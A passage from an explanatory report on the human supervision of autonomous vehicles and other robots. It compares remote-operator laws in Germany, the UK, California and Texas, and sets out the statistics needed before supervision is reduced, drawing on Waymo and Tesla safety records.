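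The ordinance that followed in 2022 has the strictest qualifications in the table. A technical supervisor needs an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field, training on the vehicle, and a driving licence. Engineering knowledge helps a supervisor understand why a sensor has failed, but the job consists largely of traffic decisions that take a driver's judgement, such as whether it is safe to cross a solid line. The technical requirement also makes supervisors scarce and expensive, which could tempt a company to give each one more cars, and the law doesn't limit how many cars one person can supervise.

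Under German law, the keeper of the car, usually the company that operates it, must compensate injured people even if nobody was at fault, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove that a particular supervisor made a mistake. The keeper must also insure the technical supervisor.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge" from journeys without one. The user-in-charge is a person in the car who must be fit to drive and ready to take over when the car signals them to. They are immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but they lose this immunity if they ignore the signal for too long. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the trip. The company behind the driving system is accountable to the regulator for how the car drives. Under an earlier law, an insurer compensates injured people first and can then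 recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The immunity directly addresses the problem of blaming the nearest person. Under it, a safety driver like Rafaela Vasquez could not be convicted for failing to notice something that an authorised car was supposed to handle, although Uber's car was a prototype and would not have been authorised. The Act leaves most details of remote supervision to regulations, which the government planned to complete for a full start in the second half of 2027. Its central safety standard requires the cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

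### California separates drivers from advisers

Under California's older rule, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, every remote operator needed the class of licence required for the vehicle. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles divided remote operators into remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate in real time, and remote assistants, who give the car information, advice or new goals.

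California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a remote driver to have a permit from the department and to have held a licence for three years. The driver must have no more than one penalty point, no at-fault crash that injured anyone, and no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence, but both must have training and a certificate for each type of task the company gives them. These rules cover testing, and a draft by California DMV (2025) would apply them to commercial services too.

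Treating the two jobs differently makes sense, because a remote driver's steering error can directly cause a crash, while a car can reject an assistant's advice. But an assistant's wrong answer can also be dangerous, as in the Austin school bus incident, and a driving licence does little to prevent such mistakes.

California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the DMV counts foreign licences as valid, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can meet the licence requirement. It also points out a gap in the limits on working hours. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of cars have no such limit. Taxi drivers in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours at the wheel. The DMV does require companies that use remote driving to explain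 how they will prevent fatigue.

The California DMV requires each company to describe how it assigns requests for remote assistance and how it decides how many assistants to have available, but sets no ratio of staff to cars. Each company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the cars are acceptably safe. For driverless cars, the safety case must cover the response times of remote assistance and the average and maximum communication delays. Tesla gave Senator Markey no figure for its communication delay, but it would have to give the DMV one before running driverless cars in California.

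In California, emergency officials must be able to reach someone at a driverless car company within 30 seconds, and the company must direct its fleet out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. Police can also send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. This power starts on 1 July 2026, and companies have 72 hours to respond to a notice, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). If the officer reports a clear danger of injury, the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 24 hours. The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would be fined and eventually lose their licence.

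The department's other powers are stronger. Before April it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it rarely did. Now it can also reduce a company's fleet, shorten its operating hours, exclude it from certain areas, or require a person in the vehicle. A regulator is more likely to act if it can order 50 cars off the road without closing the whole service.

### How SB 1246 lost its staffing ratio

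The governor signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, after the emergency-response failures described earlier. The bill was originally much stricter. One version, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 1246*, required at least one remote supervisor for every three passenger vehicles. Everyone in that job, including assistants, would have had to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence.

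Infobae reports that Waymo has about 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. If all of them were on the road, the ratio would have required 400 people on duty, compared with about 70 for the company's worldwide fleet in February. Most of the 400 would have had little to do on an ordinary day. But if every car had needed a 30-second answer at the same time, 400 people could have handled the requests in 90 seconds, while 70 would have taken almost nine minutes.

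The final law contains no ratio. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in its own planning and hazard analysis, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request for support. This fits the problem better than a ratio, because a company whose cars rarely need help needs fewer staff. But it relies on the company to predict its peak demand. If Waymo's planners had assumed that the cars would handle dark traffic signals by themselves, their estimated peak could have been far below the real one in December 2025.

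The staffing duty has an exception for mobile network failures outside the company's control. After another blackout, a company would have a reason to blame the network, and a regulator would need the logs to tell whether the problem was a lost connection or a long queue. These two explanations were already in dispute in December.

Under the final law, remote drivers must be in the United States, but remote assistants can still work abroad. Remote drivers also need a licence of the right class that is "valid for operation in California". This is slightly broader than the American licence described in news reports, because California lets some visitors drive on a foreign one. Infobae notes that Tesla has staff who can drive its cars remotely, whereas Waymo relies on assistance, so the rule affects Tesla more.

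The boundary may still cause arguments. For example, Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stranded car forward, and it could say that the software still performs the manoeuvre. If regulators always accepted that argument, a company could avoid the requirements for remote drivers by changing the buttons on its staff's screens.

SB 1246 also requires companies to send a technician immediately when a car is stranded and blocks traffic or when an emergency official asks for one. A court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for failing to do so, and up to $10,000 for each commercial car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after the official's request. At $40 an hour, keeping one technician on duty all year costs about $350,000, the same as 35 penalties of $10,000. A company that considered only the penalties might decide to pay them, but it would also risk losing its permit.

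Cities can't seek these penalties when remote staff are slow to answer or when a remote driver works from the wrong country, because those duties are in a part of the vehicle code that the penalty provision doesn't cover. Cities will depend on the state to act on slow answers, which the DMV can do by refusing to renew or expand a permit.

Cars without manual controls need a further safeguard because a police officer cannot get in and drive them away. SB 1246 requires remote staff to be able to put such a car in neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that the federal regulator will let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years.

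### Texas, drones, ships and factory robots

Texas relies mainly on authorising companies. Its 2026 rules require driverless fleets to have a licence and an emergency-response plan, EMS1 reports. Under the underlying statute, the plan must include instructions for responders on how to reach a support specialist while the vehicles are operating. The statute has no equivalent to California's 30-second limit, so a company could comply with a telephone line that is often busy. For traffic offences, Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the driver.

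In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. It would replace the pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee flights and can intervene. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, because the drones largely fly themselves. The requirements would be stricter over more densely populated areas, where a falling drone is more likely to hit someone. A final rule may differ.

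The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. The drafters agreed that every ship should have a human master, on board or ashore, with the means to intervene. The master often has time to do so at sea, where two large ships on a collision course may be visible to each other for many minutes, but may have much less time in a crowded harbour.

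ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, doesn't require a supervisor. The 2025 edition has one part for robot makers and another for installers. Both rely on safeguards such as fences, force limits and emergency stops. Engineers can use methods like the ISO 13849 risk graph to decide how reliable the control functions must be. A robot cell that sorts parcels and meets the standard can run overnight unattended. The standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignores it may find it harder to show that a robot is safe.

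### Do duties follow the stakes?

Most of these duties depend on the sector and the technology, and the stakes usually affect the details. A surgical robot needs oversight under the AI Act because it is a medical device, while a robotaxi that could kill several people falls under different laws. A mobile machine needs a supervisory function because it moves by itself. In California, a car needs remote support because there is no driver inside. This is a sensible trigger, since the driver used to perform many other duties.

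California requires more testing with a human driver for vehicles that could do more harm. According to the State Assembly's paper, a low-speed vehicle needs 10,000 miles with a test driver before driverless testing, an ordinary car needs 50,000, and a heavy truck needs 500,000. However, SB 1246 continues to exempt heavy goods vehicles from the requirement to have a two-way voice device. A stranded truck can block more of a road than a car, so its weight is a poor reason to make it harder to reach whoever has taken over the driver's duties. The DMV does require truck companies to answer an emergency telephone line.

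Lawmakers pay even less attention to the time available to prevent harm. None of the road rules requires a different form of supervision for an error that causes harm in half a second than for one that takes ten minutes. Article 14's reference to the "context of use" leaves room for this distinction, but a company has to work out for itself that a stop button helps only when someone has time to press it.

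California comes closest to testing whether a supervisor can catch errors. Companies there must assess whether remote staff are ready for each type of request. But each company designs and grades its own assessment, and the rules set no pass mark. Companies must send the DMV an outline of their training course, but they don't have to send the results.

From 2028, companies must also report every quarter on technicians' response times and on how they handled emergencies, and the DMV must publish a summary for each manufacturer. These figures should help cities see which companies leave cars in the road. Remote assistants can give wrong answers as quickly as right ones, so the figures won't show how often the assistants are wrong.

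### Fixed rules or performance requirements

A law or standard can specify the arrangement in a fixed rule, such as one supervisor for three cars, or set a performance requirement, which specifies the result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. California's 30-second limit is a performance requirement, so a company can meet it with more staff, better software for sorting calls, or fewer cars on the road.

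The best argument for fixed rules is that outsiders can enforce them. An inspector can count the people in a control room at any hour, but checking a catch rate requires records that the company controls and, as Senator Markey found, may refuse to disclose. Without a fixed minimum, a company would also be tempted to employ only as many people as it needs on an average day, which may be too few during a blackout. Fixed rules can also apply before anyone has data on a new robot.

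The argument against fixed staffing numbers and required qualifications is that they are often poor substitutes for what the regulator wants. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, written about an early version of the bill, criticised the staffing ratio and the California licence as arbitrary. It also objected that the bill treated remote drivers and assistants alike despite their different jobs. That objection was sound, and the final law no longer does so. A 1-to-3 ratio would also have removed one reason to improve the cars, because a company whose cars needed help a tenth as often would have had to employ just as many people.

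SB 1246 requires remote drivers to work in the United States, partly for the stated purpose of reducing communication delay. This requirement has a similar weakness, because Zoox's worst delay within the United States is longer than Waymo's median delay to its centres abroad. The law could instead forbid remote driving whenever the delay exceeds a set limit, wherever the driver is. Location may still matter because a court or an inspector can more easily reach a driver in Nevada than one in Manila.

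The bill's rule on technicians is harder to defend. It allows a company to use a contractor that employs at least 50 technicians. *SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's analysis of a June version, called this standard "seemingly arbitrary" and noted that a small towing firm nearby might reach a car sooner than a large contractor half an hour away. Lawmakers later added an alternative for towing firms that already work with public agencies. A limit on arrival time would have addressed the problem directly, and the DMV must now write guidelines on arrival times.

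Performance requirements can fail too, usually because they are vague. The AI Act requires "effective" oversight, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment. Both words describe a result, but an inspector can't use either to establish that a particular arrangement has failed. The word "immediately" in SB 1246 has some of the same weakness. A performance requirement needs a number, a way to measure it and someone other than the company to check the measurement.

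A regulator could run such a test for remote assistance by adapting the recorded test suggested earlier for individual supervisors. It could mix 400 recordings in which a car needed correcting into the requests that a company's agents answer during normal shifts. If the agents caught 90% of the errors, their true detection rate for similar cases would probably be within about three percentage points of 90%. At 30 seconds each, the recordings would take only a little over three hours of staff time.

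Continuous monitoring is much harder to test this way, because staging hazards for a safety driver takes a closed course and hours of waiting between hazards. When a catastrophe is rare, a regulator may have nothing to measure. Fixed limits make more sense in these cases, particularly limits on the robot, such as a maximum speed near a school or a rule that a driverless car may never pass a school bus without a second opinion.

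A law could also set a fixed rule as the default and let companies replace it by proving their performance. A robotaxi company with no independent test of its supervisors might need one supervisor for every three cars, while a company that had passed a test and a blackout drill could assign more cars to each supervisor. The default would have to be expensive enough to make testing worthwhile. Companies could keep their figures secret, but they would have to pay for the extra staff.

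## The evidence needed to reduce or end supervision

Before an operator reduces supervision of a robot, someone must show that the robot makes harmful errors less often than the break-even rate. This requires observing a great many tasks, because a good robot rarely makes such errors. Some errors made under supervision are also missing from accident records, because the supervisor corrects them before they cause harm.

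### Counting tasks without an error

Suppose a parcel arm has a probability *p* of making a harmful error in each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

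p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n tasks without an error, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its error rate, because a robot with a higher error rate would complete n tasks without an error less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An operator therefore needs about 15,000 error-free tasks to show that a robot errs less than once in 5,000 tasks, and about 150,000 to show that it errs less than once in 50,000.

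A robot arm that sorts a parcel every six seconds does 15,000 tasks in 25 hours, while a machine that draws blood from 80 patients a day would need about nine months of working days to do as many.

One error lengthens the test considerably:

| Errors seen | Upper bound | Tasks needed for 1 in 5,000 | Tasks needed for 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 24,000 | 240,000 |
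| 2 | 6.3/n | 31,000 | 310,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 39,000 | 390,000 |

An operator can't avoid this by restarting the count after each error. A robot that errs once in 5,000 tasks has a 5% chance of completing any run of 15,000 without an error, so it would pass after enough restarts. The operator and whoever checks the result should agree on the length of the test beforehand.

The test can also fail robots that are good enough. A robot that errs once in 10,000 tasks, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 tasks without an error. A longer test that allows a few errors is less likely to fail such a robot.

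Similar tasks provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. If half of the 15,000 parcels are identical boxes from one retailer, the arm has handled only 7,500 parcels of other kinds.

The bound also applies only to the robot that did those tasks, in the place where it did them. After a software update, the arm may fail in new ways, so strictly the count should restart. A company that updates its software often might then never reach the required number of tasks. Waymo pools its driverless miles across software and hardware releases, because splitting them would reduce its statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for judging the fleet's record so far, but it can hide a bad release. If a release covers 5% of the miles and doubles the crash rate, the overall rate rises by only 5%.

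Actuaries use a compromise called credibility weighting, which gives partial weight to less relevant experience. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. If an engineer decided that ten tasks done with the old software should count as one done with the new, 150,000 old tasks would count as 15,000. The weight is a matter of judgement, but it should be small after an update that changes how the arm recognises parcels and can be large after one that changes only the format of its log.

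### Errors that the supervisor prevented

The better a supervisor is at catching a robot's errors, the less an accident-free record shows about how safe the robot would be alone. If the supervisor catches 60% of the errors that would otherwise cause harm, only the other 40% cause any. After 15,000 tasks without harm, the robot might still be making such an error once in 2,000 tasks. If the supervisor catches 90%, it might be making one once in 500 tasks.

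The simplest remedy is to count every intervention as an error and add the errors that did harm. This overstates the error rate when supervisors are cautious, because some of the errors they stepped in to prevent would never have happened. It understates the rate if supervisors don't record every intervention, or if the company changes what triggers one. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) describes such a change in Tesla's driving software. The software used to hand control to the driver immediately when it met certain errors, but it now keeps trying to recover by itself. Handovers have become rarer as a result, and some of that is real improvement, but a count of handovers can't show how much.

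Engineers can also replay each intervention in a simulator, without the supervisor's input, to see what the robot would have done. Waymo did this for its cars around Phoenix in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Over about 6.1 million miles, the cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations added 29 that would probably have occurred if the safety drivers had not taken over. Counting only what happened on the road would have missed more than half of the total.

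The paper calls these simulations "not definitive". On the road, another driver might have swerved and avoided a simulated collision, or reacted badly and turned a simulated near miss into a collision. The company usually builds the simulator and chooses how the simulated drivers behave, so an outsider should check those choices. Waymo tests some of its simulator's assumptions on a closed course, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

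A third approach is to let a person do the task while the robot only indicates what it would do. Nobody is at risk from the robot's proposals, and the supervisor can't mask its errors. This works well when one decision doesn't affect the next, as in choosing a chute for a parcel. It works less well for driving, because the robot is always judged from situations that a competent human driver reached. If the robot would have braked late, the human has already slowed down, so the robot never has to deal with the result of its mistake.

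The comparison also tends to treat the person as correct. If a picker reads labels correctly 95% of the time and the arm 99%, most of their disagreements come from the picker's mistakes, so someone else has to decide which reading was right.

### The largest test so far

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it did no worse, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went into service.

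By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is nearly the smaller distance. But at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was killed when another car struck him or her. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this death counts too and raises the distance needed from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

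Less severe crashes are more common, so they give useful results sooner. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide the main independent comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and have submitted the paper to a journal. They read the reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. The table shows their results beside Waymo's own.

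| Source and driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | Crash worth reporting to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | Crash with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, 271 million | Crash with an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
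| Waymo, 271 million | Crash in which an airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Waymo, 271 million | Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals in the last three rows are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, assuming the human rates are exact. The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

Peer-reviewed work supports the same conclusion. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, mainly from Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

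Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that these comparisons mostly show that automatic emergency braking works, because they set new cars full of sensors against old cars and distracted drivers. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. But the benchmark still includes distracted and drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating the average human driver isn't the same as being safe, and British law sets the standard of a careful and competent driver.

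About half of the Waymos in the crashes that the IIHS researchers counted were empty, which makes those crashes look milder because nobody was inside to be injured. Doyeon Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that open an airbag have fallen by a similar proportion. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover injuries to pedestrians, which rarely involve an airbag. The early evidence on those was thin, since Teoh and colleagues counted only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's newer figures are more convincing. They show seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where 93 were expected.

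The choice of human benchmark can greatly change how much safer a robot appears. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for the dense streets where its cars drive, whereas the IIHS figure covers a much wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 90% lower than the human rate by the company's method and about 76% lower by the IIHS method. Both methods favour the cars, so the dispute is about the size of the difference.

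Results also vary by city. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 3% above it in Austin, where it had driven only about half a million miles and had two such crashes. A safety record from one city is therefore weak evidence about safety in another.

All these figures describe the car together with its remote staff. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the design and has helped it expand safely. The crash rates are good evidence that its cars don't need a safety driver on these streets, but they can't show what would happen if the company halved the number of remote agents. To find that out, Waymo would have to record what the car planned to do before each answer from a remote agent, and replay the cases in which the agent changed the plan.

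Crash rates also leave out cases where a vehicle blocks an ambulance or illegally passes a school bus without hurting anyone. According to Infobae, Koopman thinks combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such cases.

### How Tesla moved its monitors

Tesla has withdrawn its in-car monitors on much less public evidence. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that robotaxis were running in Austin without monitors inside. Hurd reports that staff were following in separate cars. Someone in a following car may be able to help after a crash, but is much less able to prevent one than a person with a brake pedal.

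In July, Tesla claimed that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By August, its Austin fleet appeared to be operating without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

If "notable" means a crash worth reporting to the police, the rule of three gives an upper bound on Tesla's crash rate of about 7.9 per million miles. Human drivers in Austin have about 3.5 such crashes per million miles. Tesla's record is compatible with a crash rate twice the human rate, and an average human driver would have about a 27% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash. To show that its cars cause serious injuries no more often than human drivers in Austin do, Tesla would need roughly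 18 million miles without a serious injury.

A record of 380,000 miles is too short to show whether the cars are dangerous. Motorhead, the critical blogger, finds that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have since risen faster than the robotaxis' mileage. Tesla may have better evidence from supervised driving, but outsiders would need data on interventions as well as crashes to judge it. The company refuses to disclose how often its remote staff intervene.

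Waymo withdrew its drivers more slowly. In its Phoenix data from 2019 and 2020, about 65,000 of the 6.1 million miles (roughly 1%) were driverless.

### Reducing supervision in stages

An operator can reduce supervision one form at a time, so that each stage produces evidence for the next. In the earlier example with invented figures, on-call assistance became better than continuous monitoring once the robot erred less than about once in 2,800 tasks, and was no longer worth its cost below about one error in 25,000. By the rule of three, the robot needs about 8,400 error-free tasks to justify the move to on-call assistance and 75,000 to justify ending it.

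| Change | Evidence required first | When to restore the earlier form |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval to continuous monitoring | Supervisors seldom have to reject a harmful plan, and tests with staged faults show that they can stop the robot in time | An error does harm before the supervisor can react |
| Continuous monitoring to on-call assistance | 8,400 tasks without a harmful error, including errors the supervisor prevented; the robot reaches a safe stop when nobody answers | Two harmful errors within 1,000 tasks, or a backlog of requests that puts someone in danger |
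| On-call assistance to later review | 75,000 tasks without a harmful error, including errors that an answer prevented | Two harmful errors within 9,000 tasks, or one severe injury |

Restoring supervision should take much less evidence than removing it, because more people would be hurt while the operator waited for certainty. A robot exactly at the break-even rate would make two errors in a block of tasks that long about one time in twenty, so the operator will sometimes pay a few weeks of a supervisor's wages because of a false alarm.

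The robot should also go back a stage after a major software update or a move to a new site, though for a shorter test if it handles recordings of its past errors correctly. The operator has to keep enough trained supervisors for this, because otherwise it can restore supervision only by stopping the robots.

Some robots should never reach the point where supervision ends. However good a surgical robot's record becomes, having it pause for approval before it cuts a duct may still be worth a minute of the surgeon's time. A robot taxi can't start with a person approving each action, since nobody could approve every movement of the steering wheel. It can start with a safety driver on quiet streets and then add faster roads one type at a time.

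An operator can also suspend a service before anyone is hurt. Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction zones, although federal records showed no Waymo incidents connected with freeway construction in Phoenix. The pause was sensible, but Waymo made that decision itself.

### Who checks the evidence

The operator saves wages by removing supervisors, so somebody else should check each change in supervision. Some licensing authorities, including California's, can already limit a fleet or put people back in the cars. The federal cap of 2,500 Zoox vehicles also limits how many people a mistake can affect while the company gathers evidence.

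The authority also needs usable data. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash records, removed duplicates to get 977 incidents, and reviewed the descriptions by hand. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, saying the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

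Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to judge from these descriptions which crashes people would have reported to the police. Among 112 crashes in which an airbag had opened, the model wrongly classified 20 as crashes people would not have reported, and none of those 20 descriptions mentioned the airbag. The model's output also tended to follow the operator's account of events. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these.

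An authority should get the robot's logs, with the number of tasks or miles, every intervention, the software version and the form of supervision at the time. Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory monthly mileage reports for each location and separate records for remote driving and remote assistance. An inspector could then replay a random sample of the interventions, without relying on the company to choose which ones mattered.

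### Does demanding proof cost lives?

If a robot is already safer than the people it replaces, each month spent proving it leaves people at higher risk. Waymo cites another RAND study, which compared deploying self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In the study's models, deploying earlier generally prevented more harm.

That is a strong argument against waiting for perfection, but the model assumes that the early cars are at least slightly safer than human drivers, which the evidence has to establish. Suppose human drivers seriously injure ten people a year in a town, and a robot might halve that number or double it. Replacing the drivers now would prevent five injuries a year if the robot is safer and cause ten more if it is more dangerous, so the town should be more than two-thirds sure that the robot is safer before making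 the change.

The objection is also much weaker against keeping a supervisor than against keeping the robot off the road. A robotaxi with a safety driver can already carry passengers, and if the pair is safer than an ordinary taxi, the benefit begins on the first day. Continued supervision mostly costs money. It also leads to more deaths if the wages make rides so expensive that more people drive themselves, or if the supervisor often makes the robot drive less safely. An operator that believes either is happening can measure it and use the result to argue for a shorter test.

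Moving too fast can also cause delays. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, Uber's in Tempe and one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes.

For the rarest disasters, no practical amount of testing will be enough. Showing that a robot causes a catastrophe less than once in 10 million tasks would take 30 million tasks without a catastrophe. Engineers can instead study milder events that might lead to a catastrophe, or reconstruct past catastrophes. Waymo simulated its software in fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that the software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the kinds of disaster that human drivers have already caused. For other kinds, an authority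 still has to rely on fixed limits on the robot.
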